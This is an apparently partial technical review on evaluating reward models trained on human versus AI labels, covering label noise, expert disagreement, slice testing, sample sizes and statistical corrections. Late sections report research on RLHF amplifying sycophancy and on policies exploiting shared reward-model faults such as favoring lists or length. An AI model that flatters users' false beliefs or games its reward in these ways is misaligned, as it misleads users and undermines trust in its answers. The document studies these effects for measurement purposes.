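Land and Bikel found that Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, the top scorer on RewardBench 2, matched 78% of the labels flagged as suspicious on preference benchmarks, compared with 38% for other reward models. On a slice where a tenth of the labels are wrong, that difference adds 4 points to the model's measured accuracy. They suggest that its training data may overlap with the benchmarks or that its developers may have tuned it to them. Shared AI labels are another possible explanation, since Liu and colleagues used GPT-4o and Claude models among the labelers for its training data.

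Labels attributed to humans can contain AI errors too, because crowd workers can submit a chatbot's answer as their own. *Evaluating LLM-Contaminated Crowdsourcing Data Without Ground Truth* (2025) proposes a way to detect such workers without knowing the right answers.

### When experts disagree

Experts can relabel the data, but their labels can differ from the crowd's for reasons other than error. Homan, Serapio-García and Taylor (2023) compared the labels of more than 100 crowd raters with those of trust and safety experts on 350 chatbot conversations in *All that Agrees Is Not Gold*. The disagreements followed patterns in the structure and content of the conversations and in the reasons raters gave. Homan and colleagues argue against automatically treating the experts' labels as the truth.

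Experts also disagree with one another, sometimes badly. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (Jafari, Rust and colleagues, 2026), three psychiatrists rated 360 AI answers to mental-health prompts on eight qualities. They had detailed written scales and 90 minutes of joint practice, but their intraclass correlation, a measure of agreement that here also counts differences in strictness as disagreement, ranged from 0.09 to 0.30. Averaging all three psychiatrists' ratings raised it only to between 0.22 and 0.56.

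Suicide and self-harm were among the topics raters disagreed on most. On a five-point scale, ratings deviated from their average by 0.60 points for answers that risked supporting suicidal thoughts, compared with 0.46 for answers about ADHD. This difference is statistically significant but not large. Ratings of answers that risked reinforcing hallucinations varied as much as those for suicidal thoughts.

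Interviews suggested that the psychiatrists applied different standards. One approved of answers that avoided direct harm. Another rated answers well on making the limits of AI clear only if they reminded users that they were talking to an AI, and so gave 92% of the answers a 2 on that scale.

These figures probably overstate how often the psychiatrists would disagree about a preference pair, because being equally strict with both answers doesn't change which one a psychiatrist prefers. The psychiatrist who gave nearly everything a 2 would call most pairs a tie on that quality. The study shows that psychiatrists differ on what counts as "safe enough", but it doesn't show how often they would choose different answers.

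For *DisaBench*, Kim, Tanase and Mallon (2026) collected 525 AI answers to prompts about disability. The harms are often subtle, as when a chatbot tells a blind user to touch a hot pan to check whether an egg is done. Two of four annotators with experience of disability judged each answer, and they disagreed on 27% of the answers, with an average kappa of 0.31. Agreement was lowest on pity, at 0.09, and among the highest on physical harm, which suggests that experts can settle cases like the warfarin pair.

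A fifth person then decided the 143 disputed cases and judged 57 of them harmful. The overall harm rate was 23.6%, compared with 17.5% among the answers the first two annotators agreed on. By these figures, almost half of the 124 answers finally labeled harmful got that label because one person broke a tie, so a different adjudicator could have produced a noticeably different test.

### When people want different answers

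Annotators of ordinary preference data disagree mostly for reasons other than error, according to Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) in *Diverging Preferences*. They examined two datasets in which several people had labeled every pair. Annotators preferred different answers on 39% of pairs in one dataset and 24% in the other. When the team read samples of these disagreements, more than three quarters involved matters such as length, complexity or an ambiguous prompt. Mistakes in an answer, which some annotators may have missed, contributed to 14% of the sampled disagreements in one dataset and 24% in the other.

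Reward models score pairs that annotators disagree on much like any others. Zhang and colleagues tested whether a small difference between a reward model's two scores was a sign of disagreement. They measured how often the scores were closer together on a disputed pair than on an undisputed one, where 50% is chance. The figure was 40% to 49% for standard reward models, even when their training data included every annotator's vote. A model that predicts a range of scores for each answer instead of a single number reached 62% on one of the datasets, with the same pairwise accuracy as the best standard model.

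AI judges also favor one kind of answer on some pairs that annotators disagree about. When annotators were divided between an answer that complied with a request and one that refused, the AI judge chose compliance 68% of the time and refusal 18%. If the majority label is used as the reference, a reward model trained on such choices would look accurate or inaccurate on these pairs depending on which answer happened to get one more vote.

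Two other studies find that reward models match human judgments less closely on such material. In *Beyond the Binary* (Padmakumar, Jin and colleagues, 2024), three annotators estimated how many people out of ten would prefer each answer. A reward model's predictions correlated with these estimates at 0.80 when the prompt had one correct answer and 0.57 when it had several. *Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025) collected 25 labels per item for open-ended prompts. Reward models and AI judges both tracked human ratings less well where people disagreed or rated the answers as similar. Some of that drop is inevitable, because correlations fall when there is little difference between the answers.

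A pair can reasonably be said to have no single correct label if people who know the relevant facts would still disagree after hearing each other's reasons. The warfarin pair has a correct label, because a layperson who learns about the bleeding risk will change their mind. But informed people would still disagree about which wedding toast is better, or whether every answer to a distressed user must mention that it comes from an AI. *Why Expert Alignment Is Hard* (2026) treats such disagreement among experts as part of what researchers should study. When a pair has no single correct label, a slice gap can show whose preferences each reward model matches, but not which model is better.

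One prompt can raise both kinds of question. An answer to a suicidal user might give the wrong phone number for a crisis line, which is an error, in a tone that psychiatrists would rate differently. Labeling the facts and the tone separately would keep disagreement about the tone from obscuring the error. Jafari and colleagues similarly recommend checking how well raters agree on each quality before deciding whether to average their ratings.

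### Better reference labels

Collecting several labels per pair works well against random errors. If annotators are each wrong 30% of the time, independently, the majority of three is wrong 22% of the time and the majority of five 16%. A true gap of 15 points would then appear as 6 points with one label, 8.5 with three and 10 with five. But if 60% of crowd workers overlook the drug interaction, extra labels from the same crowd make that slice worse, because the majority of three is wrong 65% of the time and the majority of five 68%.

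Some benchmarks drop pairs on which annotators disagree. *Multimodal RewardBench* (2025), for example, uses three expert annotators per item and excludes comparisons on which all three differ. This makes the remaining labels more trustworthy but removes some of the hardest items from the test. AI labels are also more reliable when the judges are unanimous, but still not very reliable. In a small check of grammar corrections in *Don't Count the Edits, Judge by the Outcome Alone* (2026), AI labels matched the human consensus 77% of the time when all three judges agreed and 58% of the time when they split.

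Having experts recheck the labels is the best remedy for shared errors on questions of fact, provided they review the right pairs. If they recheck only the 30 pairs in the 100-pair example on which the AI-trained model disagreed with the crowd, they will correct 22 labels, and the model's measured accuracy will rise to 92%. That is above its true accuracy of 84%, because the eight errors it shares with the crowd are still in the reference. It is fairer to recheck every pair on which the two reward models disagree, since only those pairs can affect the gap between their accuracies, and to hide from the experts which model chose which answer.

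For matters of taste or values, adjudication only replaces a disagreement with one person's opinion. Jafari and colleagues doubt that longer discussion would help, since it may produce conformity instead of better judgement. They suggest that experts state their approach before they start rating, so readers can compare ratings by approach.

A related option is to publish how the votes divided and score reward models against the split. If six out of ten annotators prefer an answer, a model that agrees with them earns 0.6 and one that disagrees earns 0.4, instead of 1 and 0. This suits the wedding toasts but not the warfarin pair, where a model would earn 0.6 for preferring the fluent answer because people who don't know about the risk like it.

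Very few labels were flagged in mathematics, which suggests that using checkable answers avoids much of this problem. But a check can still reward a bad answer, because a program can confirm that an answer avoids the letter "u" but not that it is good. This helps explain why 21% of labels were flagged in precise instruction following.

For hidden harm, a pharmacist could write a sound answer and remove the warning to make a flawed copy. The two versions should match in length and style, or the pair will have the same problem as the Hard pairs in RM-Bench. The correct label would then not depend on a crowd or an AI model, but the test would cover only the hazards the pharmacist thought of.

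## How should a slice-by-slice comparison be designed, and how many labels does it need?

To test the hypothesis properly, a developer has to choose the slices before seeing any results, train two reward models that differ only in who labeled their data, and gather enough test pairs in each slice to tell a real gap from chance. The last step is expensive for rare slices, because a random sample of prompts contains few prompts from them. But most of the test pairs don't need an expert's label.

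### Choosing the slices

The same problem occurs in medical imaging. In *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging*, Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues (2019) studied models that read x-rays and found performance differences of up to 20% on clinically important subsets. They call this hidden stratification, because the subsets share one label and nobody has marked them separately, and they tried three ways of finding such subsets.

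One way is to list the subsets in advance and have an expert label which examples belong to each. A radiologist did this for a model that detected 98.1% of hip fractures overall, but only 90.0% of subtle fractures and 91.1% of a less common type. For preference data, the subsets would be types of harm or subject, such as drug interactions, self-harm and tax law. This method misses any subset that the list's author didn't think of.

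Another way is to read through a model's errors. A radiologist reviewing the collapsed lungs that a chest x-ray model had missed noticed that many of the patients had no chest drain. A drain is the usual treatment, so the model had partly learned to recognize patients who were already being treated. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, it scored 0.94 on cases with a drain and 0.77 on cases without one. Its overall score was still 0.87 because 80% of the cases had drains, but the untreated cases are the life-threatening ones. A reward model could fail in the same way by learning to reward the phrase "consult your doctor", which appears in many good medical answers but also in some that omit a necessary warning.

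The third way is to let an algorithm group the test cases by the model's internal features and compare the groups' error rates. On the chest x-rays, 17% of the cases in the high-error group had a drain, compared with 84% in the low-error group, which roughly reproduced the radiologist's finding. On a set of bone and joint x-rays, the method produced nothing useful.

Newer algorithms do better, but people can misread their output. *Domino* (2022) proposes testing these methods on data where researchers already know which slices fail, and *CB-SLICE* (2026) reports beating earlier methods on tests of this kind. In a test closer to real use, Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues (2023, *Where Does My Model Underperform?*) asked 15 students to describe groups of images that an object detector had trouble with. They then checked the detector on new images that fitted each description, and counted the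 description as correct if accuracy was at least 20 points lower on those images. Descriptions of Domino's groups were correct 73% of the time, compared with 49% for a second algorithm and 35% for a random handful of errors. Descriptions that fitted nearly every image in a group were no more likely to be correct than other descriptions. When three students saw the same group, all three gave the same description only a quarter of the time.

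*Subgroup Performance Analysis in Hidden Stratifications* (Bissoto, Hoang and colleagues, 2025) used a simplified version of the Domino algorithm to find groups of chest x-rays on which a model was less than 60% accurate, while its accuracy on most groups was around 90%. Sorting patients by age, sex and other recorded traits did not reveal such weak groups. But the algorithm clusters images partly by the model's own predictions, so some of its groups may just be images the model was unsure about. Choosing "hard" preference pairs by a reward model's own margins is circular in the same way.

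Researchers have also tried slice discovery on text. *Active Slice Discovery in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Wald and colleagues, 2025) used an algorithm to choose which of a toxic-comment classifier's errors an annotator should sort into slices. The method identified several slices with competitive accuracy using 2% to 10% of the available labels. *BehaviorBox* (Tjuatja and Neubig, 2025) is closer to what a comparison of reward models needs, because it looked for differences between two language models instead of one model's errors. It found kinds of text on which two models differed even when their overall scores were almost identical. A version for reward models could cluster preference pairs by their text and by which model chose correctly.

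Any slice found by a search needs to be confirmed on fresh pairs, because the worst of many candidate slices will look bad partly by chance. *Measurement Under Selection* (Repantis, Gawde and Singh, 2026) splits the test data in half. On the first half, it compares the error gap for each candidate slice with the gaps for random groups of the same size. It then reports a slice only if the gap also appears in the second half. In one simulation with 41 candidate slices and no real patterns, using the first half alone produced a false finding 23% of the time, and requiring the gap to appear in the second half as well reduced this to 8.5%.

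Splitting the data in half makes the procedure less sensitive. With 80 examples in each half, it confirmed a true 15-point difference in error rates only 9% of the time, and the difference had to be about 36 points for it to succeed 80% of the time. Algorithms are therefore best used to suggest slices for a later test. The decision whether to adopt AI labels should be based on slices from a taxonomy that experts wrote beforehand.

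### The risk in letting an AI tag the slices

An AI can cheaply assign each pair to a slice. In *When Data Is the Algorithm*, Djuhera, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) used Llama 3.3 70B to tag five preference datasets by subject, difficulty, prompt quality and safety. Tagging is easy when the slice is medical prompts, but deciding whether an answer is subtly harmful requires the same skill that the comparison is meant to test.

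In the invented 10,000-pair test from earlier, the human-trained model was 20.7 points more accurate on the 300 subtly harmful pairs. Suppose an AI tagger finds 180 of them and also tags 180 routine pairs by mistake. Half of the tagged slice is then routine, and the measured gap falls to about 10 points. The measured gap could shrink further, because a tagger that misses the same hazards as the AI labeler will mostly find the pairs that the AI-trained model gets right.

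One safeguard is to define the slice by something that requires no judgement of harm, such as whether a prompt mentions two medicines. Another is to have experts read a random sample of the pairs the tagger left out. In this example, 120 of the 9,640 untagged pairs are harmful, so an expert who read 500 untagged pairs would find about six harmful ones. Homeyer, Geißler and colleagues (2022), in *Recommendations on test datasets for evaluating AI solutions in pathology*, similarly advise that people monitor semi-automatic annotation of medical images, which saves effort but can add its own biases.

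### Matching the two reward models

The two training sets should contain the same prompts and answers in the same order, with one label per pair from each source. The annotators and the AI labeler should work from the same written instructions, or the comparison will partly measure the effect of different instructions, as it did when researchers relabeled HH-RLHF with safety rules. Both reward models should start from the same base model. Training them with identical settings can be unfair, since the best learning rate for noisy human labels may not be the best for consistent AI labels. It is fairer to try the same list of settings on each model and keep the one that performs best on a separate set of validation pairs.

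Matching the labels this way doesn't guarantee equal overall accuracy. If the human-trained model is more accurate, the developer can train a second model on more AI labels until the two tie. A thorough study would report both the comparison with equal numbers of labels, which measures the effect of changing the labeler, and the comparison with equal accuracy, which tests whether models that tie overall fail on different prompts.

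Even two perfectly matched models will differ somewhat by chance, because training involves random choices such as the order of the data. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020) reports that changing only the random seed, the number that determines those choices, can leave ordinary test accuracy the same but change how a model does on specialized stress tests, which include slices.

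Reward models also vary in this way. *Risk-Aware Alignment Must Incorporate Reward Uncertainty* (2024) reports that, across ten reward models trained under identical conditions, the variance of the score difference between the two answers averaged 2.37 on chat pairs and 0.09 on reasoning pairs. Some slices therefore need more repeated runs than others. For language models fine-tuned with different seeds, *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) reports that variation between runs was roughly twice the error bar researchers usually report.

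Suppose a reward model's accuracy on a slice varies between training runs with a standard deviation of 2 points. The gap between one human-trained and one AI-trained model then has a standard deviation of 2.8 points from differences between training runs alone. Averaging five runs of each lowers this to 1.3 points, but adding more test pairs doesn't reduce it.

The comparison should also include more than one base model. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues found in *Helping or Herding?* (2023) that groups of reward models generalized better when their members came from different pretraining runs than when they differed only in fine-tuning seed. Models that share a base probably share many errors, so a gap found with one base model might not appear with another.

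Repeated runs can also help check the experiment itself. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) uses a null test, which compares two samples of the same model, so any difference must be noise. Here, a developer could compare two human-trained models with different seeds. If their slice gaps are as large as those between human-trained and AI-trained models, the labels aren't the cause. The developer could also deliberately flip some training labels in one slice and confirm that the test detects the damage.

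### Oversampling rare slices

A slice that makes up 3% of prompts contributes only about 45 pairs to a random sample of 1,500 pairs. The usual remedy is to draw a fixed number of pairs from each slice, then weight each slice by its share of real prompts when calculating overall accuracy.

Oversampling makes the overall comparison less precise. With 500 pairs from each of the three slices in the invented test, the routine slice has 92% of the weight but only a third of the pairs. If the models disagree on 20% of pairs, the standard error of the overall difference rises from about 1.2 points to 1.8. Having ten times as many pairs in the smallest slices is usually worth that loss of precision. Homeyer and his co-authors recommend deciding, before collecting any data, how narrow each subset's confidence interval should be and calculating the subset's size from that.

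### Only disagreements count

Pairs on which both reward models choose the same answer add nothing to the gap. The paired standard error used earlier for RewardBench 2, $\sqrt{(D - g^2)/n}$, therefore depends on the share of pairs on which the models disagree ($D$), the gap ($g$) and the number of pairs ($n$). If the models disagree on 20% of a 300-pair slice and the gap is small, the standard error is 2.6 points, and the 95% confidence interval extends about 5 points either way. If the developer tested each model on a different set of 300 pairs, and both were 75% accurate, the interval would extend 7 points either way.

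Suppose the human-trained model wins 37 of the 60 disputed pairs and the AI-trained model wins 23. The gap is 4.7 points, with a confidence interval from −0.4 to 9.7. The interval includes zero, so the difference is not statistically significant. This does not show that the models are equivalent on this slice, because the same data are compatible with the AI-trained model being 9 points worse. A small enough test will almost never find a significant difference, even if the real difference is large.

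To support a claim of parity, the developer has to reverse the burden of proof. A non-inferiority test, the kind that ALTRA-TEST applies to AI annotators, begins by fixing a margin, the largest gap that the developer would accept. The AI-trained model passes only if the data rule out a gap that large:

$$g + 1.645 \times \text{standard error} < m$$

Here $m$ is the margin, and 1.645 gives a model that is worse by exactly the margin a 5% chance of passing. The number of pairs needed is approximately

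$$n = \frac{(z_\alpha + z_\beta)^2\,D}{(m-g)^2}$$

In this formula $g$ is the true gap, $z_\alpha = 1.645$, and $z_\beta = 0.84$ if a model that deserves to pass should do so 80% of the time. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* derives a formula of the same form for detecting a difference between two models. With no true gap, the slice needs this many pairs:

| Margin | Models disagree on 10% | Models disagree on 20% | Models disagree on 30% |
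|---|---|---|---|
| 3 points | 687 | 1,374 | 2,061 |
| 5 points | 248 | 495 | 742 |
| 10 points | 62 | 124 | 186 |

At 20% disagreement and a 5-point margin, a developer needs about 495 pairs from the slice. If the slice makes up 3% of the total, finding them by drawing prompts at random would take about 16,500 pairs. If the AI-trained model is truly 2 points worse, which is still acceptable, only 3 points of the margin are left, and the number of pairs needed from the slice rises to about 1,370.

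These figures assume that every pair is independent. If a pharmacist writes ten pairs about each of 50 drug combinations, the 500 pairs provide much less information than 500 independent pairs would, because a model that doesn't know about a combination will tend to fail on all ten. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* reports that allowing for related questions tripled the standard error on DROP, a reading test with many questions about each passage. The pharmacist would do better to write two pairs about each of 250 combinations, if that many exist.

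The margin should depend on how much harm an extra error does, and five points may be too wide when the errors involve missing drug warnings. Errors in the reference labels also make the test too easy to pass. If 20% of the labels are wrong at random, a true gap of 8 points shrinks to 4.8 and falls inside the five-point margin.

### Most pairs don't need an expert

The developer can run both reward models before buying any reference labels. At 20% disagreement, the models choose the same answer on 396 of the 495 pairs, so experts need to judge only the other 99. With the random sample of 16,500, somebody also has to identify the pairs that belong to the slice, but experts still judge only about 99.

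This shortcut gives the gap but not the accuracy of either model, so it can't distinguish two good models from two bad ones. A few dozen labels on pairs where the models agree would give a rough estimate of each model's accuracy. Repeated runs also increase the number of labels needed, because experts have to judge every pair on which any two models disagree.

### Testing many slices

A taxonomy of harms and subjects can easily produce 20 slices. If two reward models are equally accurate on all 20, and the slices are independent, testing each for a difference at the 5% level gives at least one false alarm with probability

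$$1 - 0.95^{20} = 64\%$$

The simplest correction, Bonferroni, divides the 5% significance threshold by the number of slices. This lowers the chance of any false alarm to about 5%, but raises the number of pairs needed to detect a 5-point gap in a slice from about 630 to 1,200. The less strict Benjamini–Hochberg method aims to keep the expected share of false findings among those reported below a set level, such as 10%, which suits a search for slices to examine more closely. Such corrections change real conclusions. When *evalci* (2026) reanalyzed a public comparison of language models, a third of the gaps between neighbors in the ranking were not statistically significant after correction.

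Non-inferiority tests have the opposite problem. If each test has an 80% chance of passing an AI-trained model that is truly as good, the chance that it passes all 20 is

$$0.80^{20} = 1.2\%$$

A developer who set this rule would almost always reject AI labels, even if they were exactly as good as human ones. Raising the chance of passing every test to 80% would take about 1,240 pairs per slice, or nearly 25,000 in total.

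The easiest remedy is to require a pass on only a few critical slices, which the developer has to name before seeing any scores. Otherwise, the developer could pick the slices that the AI-trained model passed. With four critical slices, about 845 pairs in each (about 3,400 in total) would give an equally good AI-trained model an 80% chance of passing all four. The results can still include the other slices as exploratory findings.

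Small slices can also borrow information from one another. A method called partial pooling, or shrinkage, pulls each slice's measured gap toward the average of similar slices:

$$\tilde{g}_s = \bar{g} + \frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2 + SE_s^2}\,(g_s - \bar{g})$$

where $\bar{g}$ is the average gap, $\tau$ measures how much the true gaps vary between slices, and $SE_s$ is the standard error for slice $s$. Suppose a slice has 100 pairs, 20% disagreement and a measured gap of 12 points, while similar slices average 1 point with a $\tau$ of 3. The pooled estimate is about 4.4 points, and the typical error falls from 4.5 points to 2.5.

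Pooling works well for ten kinds of routine question, but it is risky for a slice that raises special concern, because it treats an unusually large gap as probably due to chance. Missing drug warnings could reasonably be pooled with other omitted medical warnings, but not with recipes and travel advice.

### Combining a few expert labels with many AI labels

AI judgements are cheap but may be biased, so they are unsafe as reference labels on their own. *Prediction-Powered Inference* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2023) introduced a method that uses a small set of expert labels to measure how far off the AI's judgements are and correct for the error.

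For each disputed pair, let $d$ be +1 if the expert sides with the human-trained model and −1 if the expert sides with the AI-trained model. Let $f$ be the same number according to an AI judge. With $n$ pairs that an expert has labeled and $N$ that only the AI judge has labeled, the estimate is

$$\hat{\theta} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} d_i + \lambda\left(\frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} f_j - \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} f_i\right)$$

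and multiplying it by the disagreement rate $D$ gives the slice gap. The weight $\lambda$ sets how much the AI judge counts. As *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) explains, the estimate is unbiased for any fixed weight, even when the AI is biased, because a constant bias appears in both terms inside the brackets and cancels out.

Suppose two reward models disagree on 500 of the 2,500 pairs in a slice. Experts judge a random 100 of the 500 and side with the human-trained model 60 times. The AI judge sides with the human-trained model on 48 of the same 100 pairs and on 180 of the other 400. Treating all of the AI judge's verdicts as correct would put the AI-trained model 1.8 points ahead, whereas the experts' labels alone put the human-trained model 4.0 points ahead.

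The AI judge scored the human-trained model a little higher on the experts' 100 pairs (an average $f$ of −0.04) than on the other 400 (−0.10), which suggests that the experts' sample happened to favor that model slightly. With a weight of 0.4, the estimate becomes $0.20 + 0.4 \times (-0.10 + 0.04) = 0.176$, a gap of 3.5 points.

How much this helps depends on the correlation $\rho$ between the AI's verdicts and the experts'. *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (Chen, Guo and Li, 2026) reports that when AI labels are plentiful, the number of expert labels needed falls by a share of roughly $\rho^2$. On disputed pairs that divide about evenly between the two models, $\rho$ is about $2q - 1$, where $q$ is how often the AI judge matches the expert. A judge that matches 90% of the time would save 64% of the expert labels, and a 75% match would save 25%. The AI judge that acted as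 an expert in the dietetics study matched dietitians 68% of the time, which would save only 13%. In the 100-label example, a 75% match saves about 20% rather than 25%, because there are only four AI labels for every expert label.

Disputed pairs are probably harder than average, so the match rate on them may be lower than a judge's usual score. The AI labeler that supplied the training data would be an especially poor judge. It would agree with the AI-trained model on most disputed pairs, so its verdicts would hardly vary and would provide little information.

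The method can make the estimate worse when expert labels are scarce, because the developer has to estimate the best weight from those same labels. *No Free Lunch* (Mani, Xu and colleagues, 2025) shows that, for normally distributed data, AI labels help only if their correlation with the expert labels exceeds $1/\sqrt{n-2}$, where $n$ is the number of expert labels. With 20 expert labels the threshold is 0.24, which corresponds to a judge that matches experts on about 62% of disputed pairs. The confidence intervals can also be too narrow. In one experiment with 20 labels and a correlation of 0.81, the intervals contained the true value only 87% of the time. Mani and colleagues recommend splitting the expert labels in half, choosing the weight on one half and making the estimate on the other, then swapping the halves and averaging the results.

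An AI judge may be reliable on routine medical questions but unreliable at spotting missing warnings, so giving its labels a single weight across the whole test is a poor compromise. *Stratified Prediction-Powered Inference for Hybrid Language Model Evaluation* (Fisch, Maynez and colleagues, 2024) applies the method to each group of items separately, which should help most when the judge's accuracy varies between groups.

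A simpler use of the same AI scores may capture most of the benefit. In *Human Evaluation with Automatic Scores*, Liu, Zou and colleagues (2026) sorted items from human preference datasets into ten groups by an AI judge's score and sampled from each group in proportion to its size. Adding the best fixed prediction-powered correction then reduced the mean squared error by only another 1% to 5%. They also tried collecting more labels in some groups than in others, which sometimes helped but made the estimates less accurate when the AI gave confident scores and people's judgements varied. This could easily happen with overlooked hazards.

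### What to report

*Adding Error Bars to Evals* recommends publishing scores along with the number of questions, the paired difference between models and the confidence interval for that difference. A comparison of reward models should also report each slice's share of real use, the number of disputed pairs and the variation between training runs. The table below shows invented results for a test with a 5-point margin. The counts come from one matched pair of models, and the last column gives the range of gaps across five such pairs. The upper end of each 90% interval is the figure to compare with the margin.

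| Slice | Share of use | Pairs | Only human-trained right | Only AI-trained right | Gap in points (90% interval) | Within margin? | Gap across five runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routine | 91% | 850 | 72 | 81 | −1.1 (−3.5 to 1.3) | Yes | −2.0 to 0.3 |
| Openly harmful requests | 3% | 850 | 60 | 76 | −1.9 (−4.1 to 0.4) | Yes | −3.0 to −0.4 |
| Expert medical questions | 3% | 850 | 98 | 81 | 2.0 (−0.6 to 4.6) | Yes | 0.2 to 3.5 |
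| Subtly harmful answers | 2% | 850 | 136 | 76 | 7.1 (4.3 to 9.8) | No, AI-trained model worse | 5.2 to 8.6 |
| Self-harm | 1% | 300 | 33 | 27 | 2.0 (−2.2 to 6.2) | Not shown | −1.7 to 5.0 |
| Overall, weighted by use | 100% | 3,700 | | | −0.8 (−3.0 to 1.4) | Yes | −1.7 to 0.2 |

The AI-trained model passes overall but is clearly worse on subtly harmful answers. On self-harm prompts, the gap is no larger than on expert medical questions, but 300 pairs are too few to rule out a gap of 6 points, so the developer needs more pairs before drawing a conclusion. The counts came from one matched pair of models, and experts had to judge only the 740 of 3,700 pairs on which those two models disagreed. Measuring the gaps across five runs required more labels, for pairs on which only the other models disagreed.

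## Does a gap in the reward model carry over to the model trained with it?

A gap can carry over, and training can enlarge it. One wrongly ranked pair barely lowers a reward model's test score, but training pushes the policy toward whatever scores highest on each prompt, even when the score is wrong. If the highest-scoring answers to drug questions leave out warnings, the policy can end up leaving them out almost every time, even though drug questions made up only 3% of the test. When such questions are rare, few users are affected, but those users can still get bad answers most of the time.

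### Picking the best of 16

The simplest use of a reward model is best-of-n selection, which doesn't train the policy. The policy writes n answers to a prompt, and the user gets the one with the highest score. Suppose the policy writes 16 answers to a medical question, and each independently has a 20% chance of being subtly harmful.

A reward model that always ranks harmful answers last will pick one only if all 16 are harmful, which has a probability of $0.2^{16}$, or about 7 in a trillion. A reward model that can't tell harmful answers from harmless ones will pick a harmful answer 20% of the time, the same as choosing at random. One that always ranks harmful answers first will pick one if any of the 16 are harmful, which has a probability of $1 - 0.8^{16}$, or about 97%.

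Real reward models fall between these extremes. The table below assumes that the scores of safe and harmful answers follow bell curves of equal width, with one curve shifted relative to the other:

| Accuracy on pairs of one safe and one harmful answer | Chance that best-of-16 picks a harmful answer |
|---|---|
| 100% | almost 0% |
| 75% | 4% |
| 60% | 11% |
| 50% | 20% |
| 40% | 31% |
| 25% | 54% |
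| 0% | 97% |

At 50% accuracy, selection has no effect on safety. Below 50%, it makes the answers more harmful than they would be without a reward model, and sampling more candidates increases the harm further. In the invented 10,000-pair test, the two reward models tied overall, but on subtly harmful answers the human-trained model scored 74% and the AI-trained one 53%. Under the table's assumptions, the human-trained model would pick a harmful answer about 4% of the time. The AI-trained model would pick one about 17% of the time, so it would remove hardly any of the harm in the policy's answers.

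Accuracy well above 50% doesn't guarantee safety either, because selection depends on the highest scores. Suppose a reward model ranks nine out of ten harmful answers below every safe one but scores the tenth above every safe one. Its accuracy is 90%. If 20% of candidates are harmful, 2% are overrated in this way, and best-of-16 picks an overrated answer 28% of the time. A random choice would be harmful only 20% of the time. A developer should therefore read the top-scoring answers in a critical slice as well as measure accuracy there.

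### Training with a penalty for drift

Reinforcement learning changes the policy itself. With the usual penalty for drift from the starting model, perfect training would produce

$$\pi_\beta(y \mid x) = \frac{\pi_{\text{base}}(y \mid x)\,e^{\beta r(x,y)}}{Z(x)}$$

where $\pi_{\text{base}}$ is the starting policy, $r$ is the reward model's score, and $Z$ makes the probabilities sum to one. A larger $\beta$ means a weaker penalty. If every harmful answer to a prompt scores $\Delta$ higher than every safe one, and the scores are otherwise equal, training multiplies the odds of a harmful answer by $e^{\beta\Delta}$. Starting from 20%, a $\beta\Delta$ of 2 raises the share of harmful answers to 65%, and a $\beta\Delta$ of −2 lowers it to 3%.

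Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, proved a general version of this. They studied sycophancy, which here means agreeing with a user's false belief, but the result holds for any behavior that an answer either shows or doesn't. If $p$ is the starting share of bad answers to a prompt, training changes it by

$$\frac{p\,(1-p)\,(m_1 - m_0)}{Z}$$

where $m_1$ and $m_0$ are the averages of $e^{\beta r}$ over bad and good answers. Bad answers become more common exactly when $m_1$ is larger. The exponential gives the highest scores most of the weight, so a few greatly overrated answers can reverse the direction, as they did in the 90% example.

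The factor $p(1-p)$ is close to zero if the starting policy almost never gives the bad answer, and Shapira and colleagues conclude that such a confident policy is nearly immune. Stronger optimization weakens this protection. If 1% of answers start out harmful and $\beta\Delta$ is 5, the formula predicts that 60% will be harmful after training.

### Equal accuracy, different policies

In 2023, Eisenstein and colleagues tested how policies differ when they are trained with reward models of nearly equal accuracy. They pretrained five copies of a language model that differed only in random seed, then fine-tuned each copy five times on the same preference data. This produced 25 reward models for each task and model size. The largest models averaged 69.2% accuracy on held-out pairs about helpfulness, with a standard deviation of 0.6 points.

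The models disagreed much more when choosing among new answers. Two reward models from different pretraining runs picked different winners from the same 16 candidates more than half the time. Some of these disagreements were probably harmless, since several candidates may have been equally good. But reward models from other pretraining runs scored the winners significantly lower than the model that had picked them, so part of each winner's high score was specific to that model.

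During reinforcement learning on a summarization task, the reward models agreed less and less about how to rank the policy's summaries, particularly when the penalty for drift was weak. A toy simulation in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) reproduces the underlying problem. The reward model starts out accurate on the policy's outputs, then becomes less accurate as the policy moves away from the reward model's training examples. Retraining the reward model with more weight on examples that resemble the policy's current outputs made it more accurate again.

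Many of the reward models shared some faults. In the helpfulness data, about 8% of both the preferred and the rejected answers were lists. After training, several policies gave lists about half the time, including one trained on the average score of five reward models. In a similar experiment, summaries doubled in length. Averaging reward models helped with errors that only some of them made, but not with errors they all shared.

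These experiments varied the random seed but not the labels, so they don't measure the effect of AI labels. But they show that reward models with equal accuracy can produce different policies. Comparing policies therefore requires repeated runs, as comparing reward models does.

### What benchmark scores predict

Malik and colleagues found that RewardBench 2 scores predict how useful a reward model is for best-of-n selection. They had 113 reward models each choose among 16 answers from a small open model, on seven tests that included mathematics, coding and factual questions. A reward model's average score on RewardBench 2 correlated at 0.87 with the average quality of its choices. Scores in individual domains were also informative, and the math score was an especially good guide to results on mathematics and coding. This is good evidence that a gap in one category carries over to selection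 in the same category, at least for skills with checkable answers. None of the seven tests measured safety.

For reinforcement learning, the benchmark scores predicted results much less well. The same team trained policies with 17 reward models, starting from a policy that averaged 54.1 over nine tests. The reward models with the lowest benchmark scores gave worse results, but those scoring from 49.8 to 68.5 produced policies of about the same quality, close to the 60.3 of a comparable model trained with DPO. This suggests that small differences in overall accuracy often don't matter. It is weaker evidence about slices, because an average over nine tests can hide offsetting gains and losses as easily as a reward model's overall accuracy can.

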